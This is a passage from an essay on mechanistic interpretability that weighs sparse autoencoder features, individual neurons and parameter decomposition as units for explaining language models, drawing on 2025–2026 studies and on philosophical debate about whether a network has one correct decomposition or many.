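Even with the size fixed, the features an autoencoder finds depend on its random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 dictionary entries on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared across runs. The other 70% could still be genuine. If the MLP had about 437,000 genuine features and each run found 131,000 of them at random, two runs would also share 30%. Researchers need other evidence to judge whether the features that don't recur are genuine.

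A feature that recurs and looks meaningful may still not reflect anything the network learned. Autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also produce features that people can interpret, and the usual average scores often fail to distinguish these from the features of trained models. One explanation is that text already contains many sparse patterns, such as particular words, and a random network largely preserves them. A feature that responds reliably to the word "Tuesday" might then come from the text rather than from training.

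Anton Korznikov and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. Versions with random directions or random patterns of activity scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On artificial data with known true features, ordinary autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains the right parts.

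In real language models, an autoencoder's reconstruction often isn't very good. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's residual stream with the reconstruction usually made a model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Autoencoders may have improved since, but whatever they leave out could include the function a researcher is looking for.

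These methods also assume that a direction represents the same thing at every strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a direction that steered language models towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two directions that each steered towards one task but, added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these directions specifically to have these effects, so ordinary features may be much more consistent. Still, someone who steers a model with a direction should report the strength, and shouldn't assume that doubling it produces twice as much of the same concept.

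### The case for going back to neurons

If learned features are this unreliable, neurons look more attractive because finding them requires no training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects.

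In October 2026 Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the original evidence against treating neurons as the parts of a network. Cammarata had helped to produce that evidence, which included a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons. The researchers had supposed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination, but Cammarata now reports that none of them do. He also thinks that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

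Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer originally had almost no interpretable neurons. When he changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have had more mixed neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars rather than particular kinds of car.

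This is a good test because superposition and Cammarata's account predict different results. However, it concerns modified image classifiers, and changing the architecture can have hidden drawbacks. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier change that raised the share of neurons with a clear interpretation from 35% to 60%, but may have made other features harder to find.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Each neuron in this kind of model multiplies two numbers, so its activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remain unexplained.

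The estimate doesn't show that 90% of neurons meet the dedication requirement, because a neuron with an unrelated job at each pole would count as two clean poles. If the poles were independent, only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and many of those might still have two jobs in total. The estimate is still far more favourable to neurons than earlier work, in which an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023.

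The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks most apparently mixed neurons develop during training by branching from one job into related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Watching the neuron develop makes this convincing, but a judge who sees only the finished neuron might find a connection too easily, because almost any two ideas can be linked by a few small steps. One could check for this by mixing texts that activate different neurons and counting how often judges still report a single job. Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the exact percentage, which he says varies with how many weak activations one includes.

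### Predicting what neurons do

Cammarata's colleagues tried to replace such judgements with predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these MLPs raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

They then traced which earlier components activated each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This resembles Burnston's contextual decomposition. But it avoids the danger of inventing a context for every input, because the modes are few and depend on what happens inside the network.

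Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions predicted strong activity on individual tokens well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

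The last result is the most impressive because the text was new, but the 95% is less informative than it sounds. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 100, and the judge is wrong about 5% of both active and inactive passages. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly label 95 as active and wrongly label 495 as active, so only about one in six of its positive answers would be right.

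testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks what texts the results depend on. Gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt might all activate neurons in ways that the descriptions don't cover. This seems right, and it matters particularly for anyone who wants to predict dangerous behaviour, which often begins with an unusual prompt.

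inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed per token | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (270 million weights) | 37.9% | About 14,000 |
| Largest (27 billion weights) | 21.5% | About 286,000 |

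Tigges and colleagues had also left one always-active MLP in each layer untouched. If those MLPs' neurons are included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity arose because the model sorts tokens before they reach an MLP, and a neuron that receives only a few kinds of word can't respond strongly to many.

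These results are compatible with the claim that most poles have one job, which inneratom-ai had yet to test. But they suggest that a list of jobs would leave much of a large model unexplained, because it wouldn't explain how 286,000 neurons together produce the next token. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it greatly changed the overall picture.

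### What a neuron adds

Most earlier work described a neuron by the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Each neuron in an MLP has one fixed list of numbers, its output vector, which it multiplies by its activity and adds to the stream. The activity determines how much of this vector the neuron adds or subtracts.

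Shone and Dunlap interpreted the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). According to Elie's *J-space, open models*, the method slightly changes the residual stream at some layer and records how the final layer changes. Averaging over many prompts gives that layer's typical influence on the output, which the model's output weights translate into words. Applied to a neuron's output vector, the J-lens gives the words that the neuron makes more likely. Shone and Dunlap checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

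One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated functions if we classify it by these inputs, but only one if we classify it by its output. Both descriptions can be correct on Cummins's definition, because the neuron helps to explain two capacities of the model by doing the same thing in each.

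Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. These findings make neurons good candidates for meeting the identification requirement. They are weaker evidence for dedication, since the neuron for "John" would pass the test even if it helped to name many different people called John.

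Facts in Llama were still spread out, since it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get one wrong. Those neurons generally represented related concepts. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had inferred from distributed storage that no separate state corresponds to a single belief. That may well be true of Llama too, but we can name the function of many of the neurons that produce a fact, whereas they had no way to interpret the individual units that stored a sentence.

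In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for detecting harmful text and for steering models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

Neurons may be the right units in some parts of a network and directions in others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that features overlap in the residual stream but not in the MLPs, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. The stream also needs compression more than the MLPs do. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons across 32 layers all add to a stream of 4,096 numbers. On this view, an analysis would use neurons as the units in the MLPs and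 directions as the units in the residual stream.

### Splitting the weights

Neurons and autoencoder features both describe activity, which changes with every input. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into components, because the weights are what the network computes with. The components should add up to the original weights, and the network should need only a few components on any one input.

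Requiring the components to add up is not enough by itself. Consider a layer that simply copies two numbers. We could split its weights into one component that copies the first number and one that copies the second. Or we could have one component copy whatever lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the other whatever lies along (0.8, −0.6). On the input (1, 0), these give

(0.36, 0.48) + (0.64, −0.48) = (1, 0)

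so this split is exact too. But if the two numbers are never active together, the first split needs one component per input and the second needs both. Parameter decomposition would therefore choose the first. If the inputs always lay along one of the two slanted directions, it would choose the second, with exactly the same weights. The right parts depend on what the network receives as well as on the network.

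The first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (2025), used gradients to estimate which components mattered for each input, then trained those components to reproduce the network's output by themselves. It recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, including some in superposition, but each component had as many weights as the whole network. Splitting a model with 67 million weights into 1,000 components would take 67 billion numbers.

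Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, later the same year, greatly reduced the computing resources this requires by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each of which responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a subcomponent takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is on a given input, from 0 to 1, and training checks the estimate by partly removing unimportant subcomponents at random.

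Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a full language model at Goodfire. They trained the subcomponents to meet four conditions:

- They add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder that the method keeps as a component of its own.
- As few as possible are important on each input.
- Removing any combination of the unimportant ones, wholly or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged.
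- Each is as simple as possible, which they encourage partly by penalising subcomponents that are important on many inputs.

The third condition is much stricter than a test that only removes all the unimportant subcomponents together. If one subcomponent adds 2 to the output and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Braun and colleagues would count both as important.

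Testing every combination is impossible, and random ones can miss the problem. Suppose 50 subcomponents each add 0.1 to the output and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Keeping a random fraction of each subcomponent typically changes the output by only about 0.3, because the errors mostly cancel. Removing only the 50 that subtract changes it by 5. Braun and colleagues therefore added a search for the most damaging combination, which gave the method its name, adversarial parameter decomposition.

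Even this condition doesn't settle which of two backups performs a function. If either of two subcomponents is enough to produce the output, calling just one of them important satisfies the condition, whichever one is chosen, because the other can be present or absent without changing the output. Marking both as important would be more informative, but the second condition discourages it.

Braun and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million weights. The subcomponents were about as interpretable as the features from methods that describe activity, with less feature splitting and a better balance between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. Some subcomponents of the attention layers spanned several heads, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that no single head carried the order of the names. Braun and colleagues also rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting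 emoticons. This doesn't prove they had found the model's own mechanism, but predicting an edit's effect in advance is harder than training an edit until it works.

So far, the method has needed a complicated training setup for a small model, with a network to estimate importance, a repeated search for damaging removals, and five separate training objectives. Braun and colleagues aren't confident that their objective for simplicity is the best one, and a different one could produce different components.

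Linsefors points out that the method found fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons, although it could have found more. We would expect this if MLPs don't store extra features in superposition. But the method's penalties also favour using few subcomponents, so the count isn't independent evidence about how many mechanisms there are.

### One decomposition or many

Braun and colleagues say that components that met all their conditions would be strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise think that every network has one ideal explanation. Iwan Williams and colleagues are more doubtful. Their 2025 position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, defends pluralism, the view that different questions may call for different ways of dividing up the same network.

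The example of the layer that copies two numbers gives initial support to pluralism. Both splits are exact, and which is more useful depends on the inputs and on what later layers do with the result. Someone studying a later neuron that responds only to the direction (0.6, 0.8) has a good reason to use the slanted split, even if the other one is sparser.

Pluralism doesn't have to accept every decomposition, and it would be empty if it did. A split into one part that copies the first number and another that copies 0.9 of the second is wrong because the parts don't add up to the layer. Someone who uses the slanted split but says that only its first component matters for the input (1, 0) predicts an output of (0.36, 0.48), when the layer gives (1, 0). That prediction is false whatever the purpose of the decomposition, and so is the claim that the copying network of Makelov and colleagues sends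 its number through the misleading direction.

Other decompositions are true but useless, such as Franklin-Hall's example of dividing a neuron into quarters. A pluralist can reject these as explanations and still accept that an engineer might divide a model into blocks of layers to spread it over several chips.

The more difficult problem is that with enough units to choose from, one will fit almost any function. Suppose a researcher searches a dictionary of 131,072 features for one that is active on exactly the right half of some test sentences. If each feature were on or off at random, about 128 of them would get ten sentences right by luck. With 20 sentences, the chance that at least one feature fits is still about 12%, but with 40 it is less than one in eight million. So localisation still constrains an analysis when researchers construct the parts, as long as they fix the parts before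 testing and test on enough cases to make a lucky match unlikely. The constraint disappears if they train a new dictionary whenever a function has no match.

The existence requirement hardly limits the choice of units, because some combination of weights or activity will correspond to almost any function a network performs. The identification requirement still limits it, because Piccinini and Craver wanted components that several independent methods can detect. A feature that appears in only one training run doesn't meet that standard, however sensible it looks. Whether a component is dedicated to one function depends on the choice of units, since the same network can have neurons that serve several functions and directions that each serve one.

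Two of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries might predict a model's behaviour equally well while sharing only 30% of their features. A pluralist can use either. But the two may differ on which features the model itself uses for Germany, and if no intervention could show which is right, there may be no more exact answer than what they have in common.
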